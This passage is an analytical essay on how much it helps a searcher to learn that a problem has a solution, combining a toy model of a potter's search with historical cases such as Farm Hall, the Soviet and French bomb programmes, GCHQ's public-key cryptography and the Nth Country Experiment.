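Real searchers also give up partway, often because they have tried their best ideas first. Suppose that five of the potter's approaches are strong and five are weak. If a solution exists, each strong approach has an 18 per cent chance of being the right one, and each weak approach has a 2 per cent chance. Suppose also that she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that any of them works. She now starts even without news that a solution exists, because her first try brings in 1.3 coins on average. But if all five strong approaches fail, the chance that any of the remaining ones works drops to 13 per cent. Each weak approach would then bring in only about 0.3 coins on average, so she quits.

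If she knows that a solution exists, she can infer from the same five failures that it is among the weak approaches. Each of these now has a one-in-five chance of working and brings in 2.4 coins on average, so she carries on and finds the glaze after about three more tries. Without the news, she would have missed it in one in ten cases where a solution existed.

Psychologists have tested this effect on persistence. Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, gave people unsolvable puzzles about measuring water with jars, after telling them truthfully how likely a problem was to be solvable. Across three experiments, people worked longer when they had been told a solution was more likely, which shows that they use such information when deciding whether to continue.

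The effect matters less if people rarely give up anyway. In the experiments reported in *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, most students kept trying an unsolvable problem, and few quit even when asked to reflect on how confident they were. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues compared 3,632 people with an optimal rule for abandoning buttons that paid out at unknown rates in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*. People broadly followed the rule, but they stayed too long with poor buttons. If researchers are equally stubborn, doubt ends fewer searches than the potter's arithmetic suggests, and knowing that a solution exists would keep fewer searches from being abandoned. But these tasks were short and had small stakes, and a laboratory that has to pay its staff every month has stronger reasons to stop.

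News of a success can also narrow the list of approaches worth trying, if the searcher knows something about the first inventor. A working method must have been feasible with the inventor's means, time and budget. Suppose four of the potter's original ten approaches need a larger kiln than her rival owns. She can cross them off, which leaves six and cuts her expected number of tries from 5.5 to 3.5. The news has then supplied 3.1 of the 5.6 bits, or 54 per cent, slightly more than Wiener's figure.

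Knowing that a solution exists also lets a searcher rule out methods the first inventor could not have used. Unlike the effects on starting and persisting, this shortens a successful search. It helps most when the first inventor had little money or worked quickly. A glaze that someone made in a month in a back-garden kiln must be fairly simple. Other countries learned less from the American bomb, because a project with two billion dollars could have used almost any approach. They did learn that some method could work within a few years using the industry of the 1940s.

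A searcher may be unable to carry out the method that worked for the inventor. If the potter can try only six of the ten approaches and doesn't know which one her rival used, her chance of finding the glaze falls from 1 to 0.6. She expects to spend 4.5 coins and win 7.2, so the search is still worthwhile, but her expected profit is 2.7 coins instead of 6.5.

### What imitators save

Companies that copy a rival's product already know that it can be made, so their costs offer a rough check on the model. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues published the first systematic measurements in 1981. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*). On average, imitating a product cost 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took 70 per cent as long. The costs covered everything from applied research to building the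 factory and launching the product.

Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, about half of the products cost imitators either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents did not reveal. Nobody had yet produced an imitation of 14 of the 48 products, so the figures for those are the innovating firms' estimates.

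In the ten-approach model, knowing only that a solution exists would save an imitator nothing compared with an innovator who succeeded, since both need 5.5 tries on average. Narrowing the list of approaches could account for some of the saving that Mansfield found, but imitators also had much better sources of information. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed firms in 130 lines of business and asked how well various methods worked for learning about a rival's new products. On a scale from 1 to 7, taking the product apart scored 4.8, buying a licence 4.6, hiring the rival's researchers 4.1 and reading its patents 4.0. Independent research scored highest, at 5.0. Levin and colleagues also cite a later survey in which Mansfield found that rivals usually understood what a new product was and how it worked within six to twelve months.

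The average saving of about a third therefore reflects much more than existence knowledge, but it isn't a strict upper limit on the value of that knowledge. Factories and marketing cost money however much the imitator knows, so the saving on research alone may have been larger. Comparing costs also doesn't show how many firms started only because a rival had succeeded. Other firms imitated 60 per cent of the patented successes in Mansfield's sample within four years, but they could see both that the products worked and that they sold.

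Levin and colleagues' survey also suggests that competitors were held back more by a lack of ability than by doubt. In the typical industry, respondents thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, even though any competitor could learn that the product existed. Major innovations usually took one to three years to duplicate. In 30 of 127 industries, the typical respondent expected copying a major patented product to cost more than the original research and development.

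### Unlisted approaches, unequal odds and confident searchers

The model's most generous assumption is that the working approach is on the potter's list. If she had instead given a 0.2 chance to a solution on her list and another 0.2 to one she hadn't thought of, the merchant's news would raise the chance that her list contains the answer only to one half. Working through her ten approaches would cost 7.75 coins on average and win 6, so she still wouldn't start. She would need to be about 61 per cent sure of her list before the search paid. The news might still lead her to look for new ideas, but the value of approaches that nobody has imagined can't be calculated in this model.

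Unequal odds generally help the searcher. With the five strong and five weak approaches, a potter who knows that a solution exists needs 3.5 tries on average if she starts with the strong ones. She also has less left to learn about which approach works, so a larger share of the total information comes from learning that a solution exists. If the prior chance that one exists is 0.2, that share rises from 41 to about 45 per cent.

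The model also assumes that a single try is enough to show whether an approach works. If the method takes tacit skill, the right approach may fail when a beginner tries it. Suppose it succeeds only half the time. The potter may then have to retry approaches that failed, and she needs 15.5 tries on average even though she knows a solution exists. Since the prize is 12 coins, she doesn't start. News that a difficult craft is possible may therefore be of little use to a beginner, but a skilled potter could act on it.

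A searcher who was already confident gains least. If the potter had put the chance of success at 0.9, she would have started anyway and, in the basic model, carried on to the end, so the news would save her no tries. The British physicists who were convinced by 1941 that a chain reaction was achievable were close to this position.

A large project, however, needs more than one person's agreement. Its scientists may be 90 per cent sure that it will work, while the officials who control the money put the chance at 20 per cent. By the potter's arithmetic, the scientists would start and the officials would refuse to pay, so news of someone else's success would change only the officials' decision. The value of knowing that a solution exists then depends on the doubts of whoever can stop the work, even if the experts have none.

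## What happened when people learned only that a thing could be done

News of someone else's success matters most, by the potter's arithmetic, when only doubt keeps a skilled searcher from starting. Historical cases can test this only roughly, because people rarely learn just that something works. The most useful cases have records of what people knew beforehand, what the news added, and what else might explain what they did next.

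### Farm Hall

The best-documented case is that of ten German scientists whom the British held at Farm Hall, an English country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946. The British recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. Most of the scientists had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, and the most eminent was the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The record has gaps because the listeners kept only what they thought useful to intelligence, translated it into English and reused the discs.

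The prisoners already knew the principle of the bomb. According to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible but would take many years, so Germany could not build one during the war and its enemies probably could not either. In 1942 the German government accepted this and supported a small reactor project instead. Heisenberg doubted that anyone could produce enough of the right kind of uranium, but not that it would explode.

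Before dinner on 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn, a chemist who had helped discover fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. When Hahn told the other prisoners, Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. It had not, so he said that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. At nine o'clock the prisoners heard the official announcement of an enormous project, and they stopped doubting the news.

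Heisenberg may have dismissed such a report before. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, he recalls that about a year earlier someone from the German Foreign Office asked him about an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He replied "with complete conviction" that it was not possible. The day after recalling this, he told his colleagues that in July 1944 he had assured a senior SS official that an American bomb was absolutely possible. The two stories are hard to reconcile, so his disbelief at dinner, which the microphones recorded as it happened, is better evidence of his doubts than his memory of them.

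After the nine o'clock announcement, the conversation turned at once to how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck and Karl Wirtz named three possible ways of separating uranium, two of which the Manhattan Project had used. Late that evening Heisenberg tried to work out for Hahn how much material a bomb needed. His answer was far too large. At dinner Hahn had already reminded him that he used to give a figure one-fortieth of the one he was now quoting. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995), in *Bomb Apologetics*, found that his arithmetic was also wrong, since his own method gave thirteen times the amount he named. They add that the method itself had nothing to do with how a bomb works.

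Heisenberg told Hahn that he had "never worked it out" because he had never believed that anyone could obtain the pure material. Eight days later, on 14 August, he gave his fellow prisoners a largely sound lecture on the theory.

Historians and physicists disagree about what happened in those eight days. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation during the war, and doubt that he understood the physics of the bomb in depth even at Farm Hall. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, concluded from the mistake on 6 August that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon. He thought Heisenberg had perhaps not wanted to know the answer. Gottstein, who reports Bethe's view, worked for years at the institute that Heisenberg directed after the war and is sympathetic to him. He thinks Heisenberg had made only rough estimates, spent three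 years on other subjects, and forgotten the figures. He believes the lecture shows that Heisenberg could have found the theory earlier if he had concentrated on it.

Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz suggested that Heisenberg knew better at dinner but hid it, because he still believed that the Germans were ahead and wanted to keep their knowledge as a bargaining chip. Gottstein considers this more elaborate explanation possible but less likely. If Meyer and Schwarz are right, Heisenberg learned very little physics from the news. But he made his worst calculation late that evening, in private, when he already knew that the Americans had a bomb and that his bargaining chip had lost most of its value. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he was hiding a deeper understanding from Hahn.

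On every reading except Meyer and Schwarz's, Heisenberg had left a calculation undone for years and did it within eight days of learning that someone had succeeded. The news gave him a reason to do it, whether he had previously lacked the understanding, the wish or only a reason. This fits the search model well, because he was one of the best physicists in the world and had plenty of time, which was all the attempt needed.

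He also learned more than the fact that the bomb had worked. The official announcement told him the scale of the project and confirmed that the bomb used uranium, and the prisoners then read the newspapers avidly. Colleagues were asking him questions, and his reputation was at stake. The lecture he produced in those eight days therefore shows what an expert could do with the news and a week of press reports.

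A bomb would have been another matter. Harteck said that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workers on it, and Heisenberg said that in 1942 his group would not have had the courage to recommend employing 120,000. Their colleague Erich Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have been beheaded. Knowing in 1942 that a bomb would work would have removed that risk, but it would not have supplied the workers. Nor would it have protected the factories, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, another of the physicists, was certain the Allies would have bombed.

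Weizsäcker also showed how easily someone who knows only that a thing works can be wrong about how it works. On 7 August he read in a newspaper that the Allies could not yet control atomic energy. He inferred that they had no working reactor and that the Germans' own reactor research would still be valuable. The Americans had in fact been running reactors since December 1942.

### The Soviet response to Hiroshima

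On the night of 6 August the prisoners also wondered who would build the next bomb. Heisenberg thought that good Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could build one too. Hahn replied that the Americans and British were vastly superior at separating uranium. Wirtz and Weizsäcker agreed that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years, but it took four.

The Soviet government acted quickly after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 it put the atomic project under a Special Committee with far greater powers and resources, led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. Until then the project had been small, and Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes it in 1945 as still "in the cradle". Its first kilogram of uranium metal was made in autumn 1944, and its only atomic laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went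 to Germany in 1945 to look for equipment, documents and people, and Oleynikov thinks their absence must have almost stopped work in Moscow for about two months.

But Soviet leaders had known about the American effort for years. Soviet spies had learned of Western work on a bomb by September 1941, the Edinburgh researchers Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article. A month before the first American test, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, sent Moscow a detailed description of the design. According to a recollection reported by Gottstein, Russian observers also noticed during the war that every American physicist they thought capable of building a bomb had stopped publishing. When President Truman told Stalin about a terrible new weapon two weeks before Hiroshima, Stalin seemed unimpressed. In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021)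 thinks this was probably because Stalin already knew about the bomb from Fuchs.

The bombing of Hiroshima may still have given Moscow important evidence that the stolen papers were genuine. Oleynikov notes that the Soviet project had a lot of intelligence about the American bomb but had yet to test that intelligence. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Beria suspected the material was disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. If the bombing made the material believable, then knowing that a bomb could work was more useful to the Soviet Union than to a country without spies.

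Soviet physicists had looked for this kind of knowledge that spring. In May 1945 one of them, Georgy Flerov, wrote from Dresden that he planned to question freed prisoners as they crossed into the Soviet zone and to search a site for radioactivity. He hoped to find someone who had been nearby at the time, and to get "objective confirmation of the fact". His letters are deliberately vague, but Oleynikov infers that he was trying to find out whether the Germans had tested an atomic bomb. Nobody has published what he found. Evidence of a test would not have taught him how to build a bomb, but he still thought it worth looking for witnesses among at least ten thousand people a day.

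The dates of the Soviet reorganisation allow a rough comparison. For almost four years Soviet leaders knew that other countries were trying to build a bomb, and kept their own project small. For most of that time they were fighting for survival and had little to spare. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but they reorganised the project only in August, two weeks after a bomb had visibly worked. The search model predicts this timing when scientists are confident and the officials who control the money are not. But one would also expect a government that had just watched a rival destroy two cities to reorganise its project then, whatever it had believed about the physics.

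The date of the first Soviet test, August 1949, is even harder to interpret because Soviet scientists had information from spies and, from 1946, the Smyth Report in Russian. They also had German specialists and captured uranium, which Oleynikov concludes were not essential but certainly sped up the work.

### Ellis and Cocks

Until about 1970, cryptography experts assumed that two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. Distributing keys was expensive and risky, but few people looked for an alternative because one seemed impossible.

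James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company that described a way to protect a phone call. The listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it from what he hears. He needs no secret from the speaker, because he made the noise himself. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work in a similar way, and in January 1970 he set out a proof that they could. In a 1987 history of the work, he called this an existence theorem. His proof relied on look-up tables far too large for anyone to build, and he did not know enough number theory to replace them with something practical.

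Others at GCHQ looked for a practical version for more than three years without finding one. In the autumn of 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician trained in number theory, joined the agency, and a few weeks later a colleague described Ellis's idea to him. According to Simon Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), Cocks found a practical method that evening in about half an hour. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method, which became one of the most widely used in the world.

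This case only partly fits Wiener's claim. Ellis proved that secret messages without a shared key were possible in principle, and Cocks then found a way to send them. In one respect Cocks started with less than existence knowledge, because nobody knew whether a practical method existed. But he also had something closer to approach knowledge, because Ellis had described the kind of mathematical operation a solution would need, one that is easy to carry out and hard to reverse without special information.

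Cocks's colleagues had heard the same news and had failed, so the news alone was not enough. His training set him apart because it made one such operation, multiplying large prime numbers, an obvious thing to try. The news was probably not necessary either. The MIT group had never heard of Ellis's proof. They had read a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, which explained what a system of this kind would have to do but did not prove that one could exist. They found a method within about a year. A clear statement of the problem may therefore have mattered more than knowing that it had an answer.

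The case still supports a modest version of the 1945 argument. Capable people had not looked for public-key encryption because they believed it was impossible. After Ellis proved it was possible, GCHQ thought the problem was worth describing to a new recruit.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Heisenberg and Cocks needed little more than paper, but most dangerous projects need workshops. The most serious objection to the 1945 argument concerns those projects. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a bomb depends on skills that exist only in the people who have them. If every designer retired without training a successor, those skills would disappear. A country that wanted the bomb back would have to go through something like the original invention again, even if it still had the textbooks.

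Their evidence begins with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected that producing the fissile material would be hard and turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them engineers working on problems the physicists had not foreseen.

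Soviet designers set out to reproduce the American bomb that Fuchs had described. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, and also took longer than the Manhattan Project. Both countries knew that the bomb worked and had much of the recipe, so the time they took makes it hard to believe Wiener's claim that knowing an answer exists is half the work.

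Comparing total times is a crude test, however, because the Soviet and British programmes also had to build an industry. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing the material in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. A poorer country that matches a rich country's time may have saved much work by knowing what was possible. Nobody can say how long the Soviet Union or Britain would have needed without that knowledge.

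Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a cleaner comparison, the American laboratory at Livermore. The United States founded it in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. Its staff had the support of American industry and access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion was so feeble that it left the test tower standing. Dennis attributes the failures partly to inexperience and partly to the designers' wish to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos. The second reason weakens the case as evidence about skill, because the designers knew that bombs worked but nobody knew whether these particular designs would.

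Pakistan may be a better example. If press reports are correct, China gave it the plans for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn the skills behind the plans. Even ordinary supplies can cause trouble. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who points out that Soviet washers and solder differed from American ones, so Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even in the few cases where they had full American details.

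Even in open science, where nobody is trying to keep a secret, people who know that something works can fail to reproduce it. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, so everyone in the field knew that it worked and could read how. Builders elsewhere still often failed unless one of Lawrence's students helped them. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the country, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded.

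Dennis does not think that a lack of tacit knowledge can stop a determined country. He calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a programme without it is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also observes that anyone who tries to build a bomb today knows that it is possible, which the Americans did not. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that their research does not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

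Their argument about forgetting also does not apply to the knowledge that a thing can be done. Skills can be lost when the people who have them die, but people would still remember Hiroshima after nuclear weapons were abolished. A country that started again might have to repeat much of the original work, but it would know that a bomb was possible.

### Materials, and the countries without a bomb

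A country that knows only that a bomb works lacks more than skill. Shapin, reviewing Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, writes that the ability to produce the material drove the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever the value of design secrets. Wellerstein himself thinks that sensitive information has mattered less than export controls, diplomacy and treaties. Winston Churchill similarly told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the secret to keep was the practical methods of production, which the Americans had developed at enormous expense. He added that this was not a matter of scientists or diplomats sending over formulas.

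The small number of nuclear powers suggests that knowing a bomb works is not enough to produce one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By 1980, according to Shapin's figures, 22 countries had civilian nuclear power plants, but only six had tested a bomb, and observers believed that Israel had one as well. Every other government had known for 35 years that a bomb works, and many had reactors, trained physicists and access to a large open literature.

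Most of those governments never tried to build a bomb, so these numbers are weak evidence of how far existence knowledge would carry a country that wanted one. The countries that tried and failed are more informative. Iraq spent heavily and was skilful at buying equipment, but by the time of its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991 it had not worked out how to produce the material or design the weapon. Libya reportedly arranged to buy a complete production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Both governments had ample proof that a bomb could work, but the practical problems of making one mattered more for them.

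### Three physicists and the open literature

An American experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified parts of the reports.

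The organisers tried to keep the designers from learning anything from the experts around them. They required the designers to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because a "raised eyebrow" or a look of surprise might have revealed whether an idea was good. The organisers evidently believed that a hint about which approach works could greatly help a competent physicist, even without a technical explanation.

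The work was planned for one year but took three, and used about three person-years. The designers chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to present their design. They learned whether it would have worked only after their final briefing, when James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

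In their report, the young physicists compared themselves with the scientists of wartime Los Alamos, who had far more people and experience. They listed two advantages of their own, the knowledge that a bomb could be built and a large technical literature published since 1945.

The experiment could not separate the benefit of knowing that a bomb was possible from the benefit of having the published literature. That would have required a second team, equally able and with the same library, whose members did not know whether a bomb was possible, and by 1964 nobody could have assembled such a team. The designers probably gained more from the literature. Their confidence mattered less than it would have in a real project, because the laboratory was paying them to carry on whatever they believed.

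The project tested only design. Nobody made the material, built the device or set it off. By the project's own estimate, a plant to make the material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. Any small country that hoped to follow the three physicists would first have had to meet those costs and learn the same practical skills as Iraq and Pakistan.

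Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed the designers in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also used the laboratory's computers, and an appendix to their report lists possible security leaks they had noticed at Livermore and in print. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts question the designers' confidence in their result, and the government still withholds the evidence that would settle the matter.

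Even so, the experiment limits what MacKenzie and Spinardi can claim. Three people who had never designed a weapon apparently produced a workable design on paper, without anyone to teach them the skills. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to matter less for theory and calculation than for making things. Frank otherwise agreed with the two sociologists. In his introduction to the briefings, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

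### Which projects the news moves

Knowing that a thing could be done helped more in some cases than in others, depending on whether doubt had been holding the searchers back, how many resources an attempt took, and whether they already had the skills.

| Case | Had doubt held back the work? | Was an attempt cheap? | Were the searchers skilled? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg's calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | A largely sound theory in eight days |
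| Ellis's proof at GCHQ | Yes | Yes | Yes, once Cocks had joined | Three years of failure, then a method in one evening |
| The Soviet project | Among officials, perhaps | No | Largely | A reorganisation in two weeks, and a bomb in four years with stolen plans |
| Libya's purchases | No | No | No | No bomb |

Knowing that a thing could be done had its clearest effect where all three answers were yes. A mathematician or theoretical physicist who learns that a problem has a solution can start work that evening, and may need nothing else. The sample is small, and it is biased because people retell successes and forget failures. The failure of Ellis's colleagues would have been forgotten too if Cocks had not joined them and succeeded.

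When a project is expensive, the news that it can work can determine whether anyone funds it, but does little to help the people who carry it out. Soviet officials could release money within two weeks of Hiroshima, but the factories still took years. In the 1945 dispute, the scientists were right that Hiroshima would make other governments start their own projects. Groves was right that most of the difficulty lay in engineering, although he badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to overcome it.

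Learning that something can be done changes almost nothing for people who never doubted it but lack the skill or materials to do it. Every country that has considered building a nuclear bomb since 1945 has been in this position, because all of them knew from the start that one works.

A project can move from one group to another as tools improve. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that laboratories everywhere now use. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, so a newcomer gained little from knowing that others had succeeded. Later, manufacturers built much of that skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. As equipment replaces more of the skill in a field, attempts become cheaper and more people can make them. The knowledge that something works can then become useful to people who couldn't have used it when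 the news first came out.

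## Knowing which approach works

The news that reached Heisenberg and Cocks gave each of them some knowledge of which approach worked. This is more than knowing that some method works, but less than having the recipe.

### From a hint to a recipe

Approach knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose the potter knows that one of her ten approaches to a red glaze works, and that she could fire each at four heats for four lengths of time. That makes 160 methods. If a merchant tells her that the rival's glaze contains a metal, and five of her approaches use one, 80 methods remain. If he says the metal is copper, which only one approach uses, 16 remain. If he adds that the rival uses the lowest heat, 4 remain. She then has 5.3 of the 7.3 bits she needs to identify the method, or nearly three quarters, although nobody has told her a quantity or a firing time.

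No sharp line separates a detailed hint from a recipe. News of a success also varies in strength. The merchant may have seen one good pot or a warehouse full of them, and only the warehouse shows that the method works on a large scale.

### A solution in yes-or-no answers

The merchant can reveal the right approach without naming it, even if he answers only yes or no. The potter lists her ten approaches and asks whether the right one is in the top half. His answer leaves five. She asks about two of those, which leaves two or three, and continues in the same way. Three answers can distinguish at most eight possibilities (2³) and four can distinguish sixteen (2⁴), so she never needs more than four. A list of a thousand approaches would take up to ten answers, and a list of a million up to twenty.

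The potter can ask the merchant about half the list at once, whereas each firing tests only one approach. If he will confirm or deny only one approach at a time, she needs 5.4 answers on average, almost as many as the 5.5 firings she would need without him. Even then, asking him takes less work than firing pots.

Computer science has a more surprising result, about puzzles in which each of several statements must be true or false so that every clue holds. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may each come to dinner or stay at home, and the host has four clues:

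1. At least one of Ann and Ben comes.
2. If Ann comes, Cara comes.
3. Ann and Cara do not both come.
4. If Ben comes, Cara comes.

There are eight possible guest lists. The host has a machine that lights a green lamp if a puzzle of this kind has a solution and a red lamp if it has none. He enters the four clues and sees green, so he knows that some guest list works. He adds the clue "Ann comes" and sees red. Since the original puzzle has a solution, Ann must stay at home. He replaces that clue with "Ann stays at home", adds "Ben comes", and sees green. He adds "Cara comes" and sees green again. He now knows that inviting Ben and Cara without Ann solves the puzzle, although the machine only showed him whether solutions existed.

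Computer scientists call such a problem self-reducible, because anyone can find a solution by asking whether smaller puzzles of the same kind have one. For a puzzle with n statements, it takes one question to establish that a solution exists and at most n more to find one among the 2ⁿ combinations. With a hundred statements, that means at most 101 questions instead of a search through about 10³⁰ combinations.

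The first green lamp gave the host only existence knowledge. He learned the rest by choosing new questions, which had to be specific. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is a product of smaller ones without finding them. Learning that 91 is such a product does little to identify its factors, but three narrower answers are enough. If 91 has no factor from 2 to 5, has one from 6 to 7, and is not divisible by 6, it must be divisible by 7.

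Real rivals seldom answer a long series of questions truthfully. But an official who judges each question separately, and thinks one more yes reveals little, could disclose an entire approach in a few answers. The organisers of the Nth Country Experiment guarded against this by making the designers communicate with the committee in writing.

### The routes in the Smyth Report

The American government published the Smyth Report partly to limit what the project's staff could say. Brodie pointed out that the report described five separate ways of producing bomb material and showed that all five had worked. The chapter titles alone name three of them. However, the five had not all succeeded to the same degree. The project dropped one at the pilot stage, when two others looked certain to succeed, and used another only in a small plant.

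Brodie thought any of the five approaches would have been enough for a bomb. The Americans had pursued them all at once in case some failed, but a country that had read the report could choose just one. He believed a careful reader could probably tell which was the easiest and most productive. He found more clues in the costs that Groves had made public, and noticed that a forecast of running costs left out one of the main sites. He argued that the government could silence its scientists but could not make them all lie, and that an informed listener could learn from what they left out.

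He concluded that another country could match American production approximately for less than half the cost. This was a judgement rather than a calculation. The choice of a single process was only one of his reasons, since the Americans had also built in a hurry and paid wartime prices.

Such a disclosure can help even a searcher who already expects to succeed, as a version of the potter's problem shows. Suppose the potter has five ways to make a pigment, and each has an even chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 31 in 32, so learning that one does gives her only about 0.05 bits of information. Learning that all five work gives her 5 bits. If she is in a hurry and would have started all five at once, each costing a coin, the news saves her four coins. If she has time to try them one after another, it saves her less than one coin on average.

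The Soviet Union quickly translated the Smyth Report into Russian and printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Soviet scientists, who also had information from spies, consulted it when they met certain obstacles. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, later called the report's details invaluable to any country starting atomic work. In a wide field of research, he wrote, nothing is more important than knowing in advance "which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success". He still thought the Americans had been wise to publish it, because complete silence would have made the public eager for information and led to leaks.

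Groves allowed the report to reveal which production methods had worked because he thought people could easily learn this from the newspapers. He was stricter about the design of the bomb. Smyth had already left nearly all the numbers out of his February 1945 draft of the chapter on Los Alamos, but the censors wanted further cuts. Wellerstein quotes an April letter in which Smyth explained that he could state the design problem in general terms, but that "the approaches to solution that have been made will be omitted". The censors evidently thought an approach could be worth hiding even without its numbers.

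They also removed one sentence between the first printing, in August 1945, and the Princeton University Press edition the next month. The sentence stated that an unforeseen effect had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Readers could learn from it that the approach worked but that they should expect trouble. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence word for word in the Russian translation, although the translators had apparently worked mainly from the Princeton edition. He concluded that at least one Soviet expert had examined the report in great detail.

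Anyone who compared the two American editions could see which sentence the censors regretted publishing, so the cut may have drawn attention to the problem it was meant to hide. Kramish's discovery shows that Soviet readers had the sentence, but it doesn't show that the cut made them take it more seriously. The cut had little chance of working, because about a thousand copies of the first printing were in circulation and the official British edition kept the sentence.

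### The French hydrogen bomb

In 1967 a British official reportedly helped France recognise which of its own designs for a hydrogen bomb was right. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives the fullest account. From 1962 to 1966, Pierre Billaud directed Limeil, the laboratory near Paris where French scientists designed nuclear weapons.

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb eight and a half years later. China took less than three years between the same two steps. Billaud's French team knew that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they used, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were. The team also had better computers than the Americans had in the 1940s. But the clues were so cryptic that the team did not know what to do with them.

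The French case is weak evidence of how much such clues help a determined searcher, because the defence ministry had refused to pay for the research. In January 1966 President Charles de Gaulle, who feared that China would get the hydrogen bomb first, demanded a test by 1968. Billaud and Journé write that once the priority was clear, the scientists found the missing idea in less than two years.

Michel Carayol, a scientist at Limeil, set out that idea in a brief paper in April 1967, but his colleagues did little with it. Luc Dagens, who led the research, told Billaud that Carayol's design must work but carried on with his own. Billaud, by then an adviser in Paris, found it strange and did not support it, which he later regretted. At a meeting on 4 and 5 September, the research director, Jean Viard, scheduled three tests for the following summer, two of Dagens's designs and one of Carayol's.

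Meanwhile Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had approached the French military attaché in London at embassy parties. The British could tell from the fallout of French tests that France had made no real progress. Cook first hinted only that the French should look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché brought more specific information to Paris. It was brief and technical, without drawings or detailed calculations, but the deputy head of the weapons programme saw at once that it matched Carayol's design.

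Two days later the programme's leaders redirected the tests to that design. They also planned a third device in case the British had misled them, but never tested it, because the first two worked in August and September 1968.

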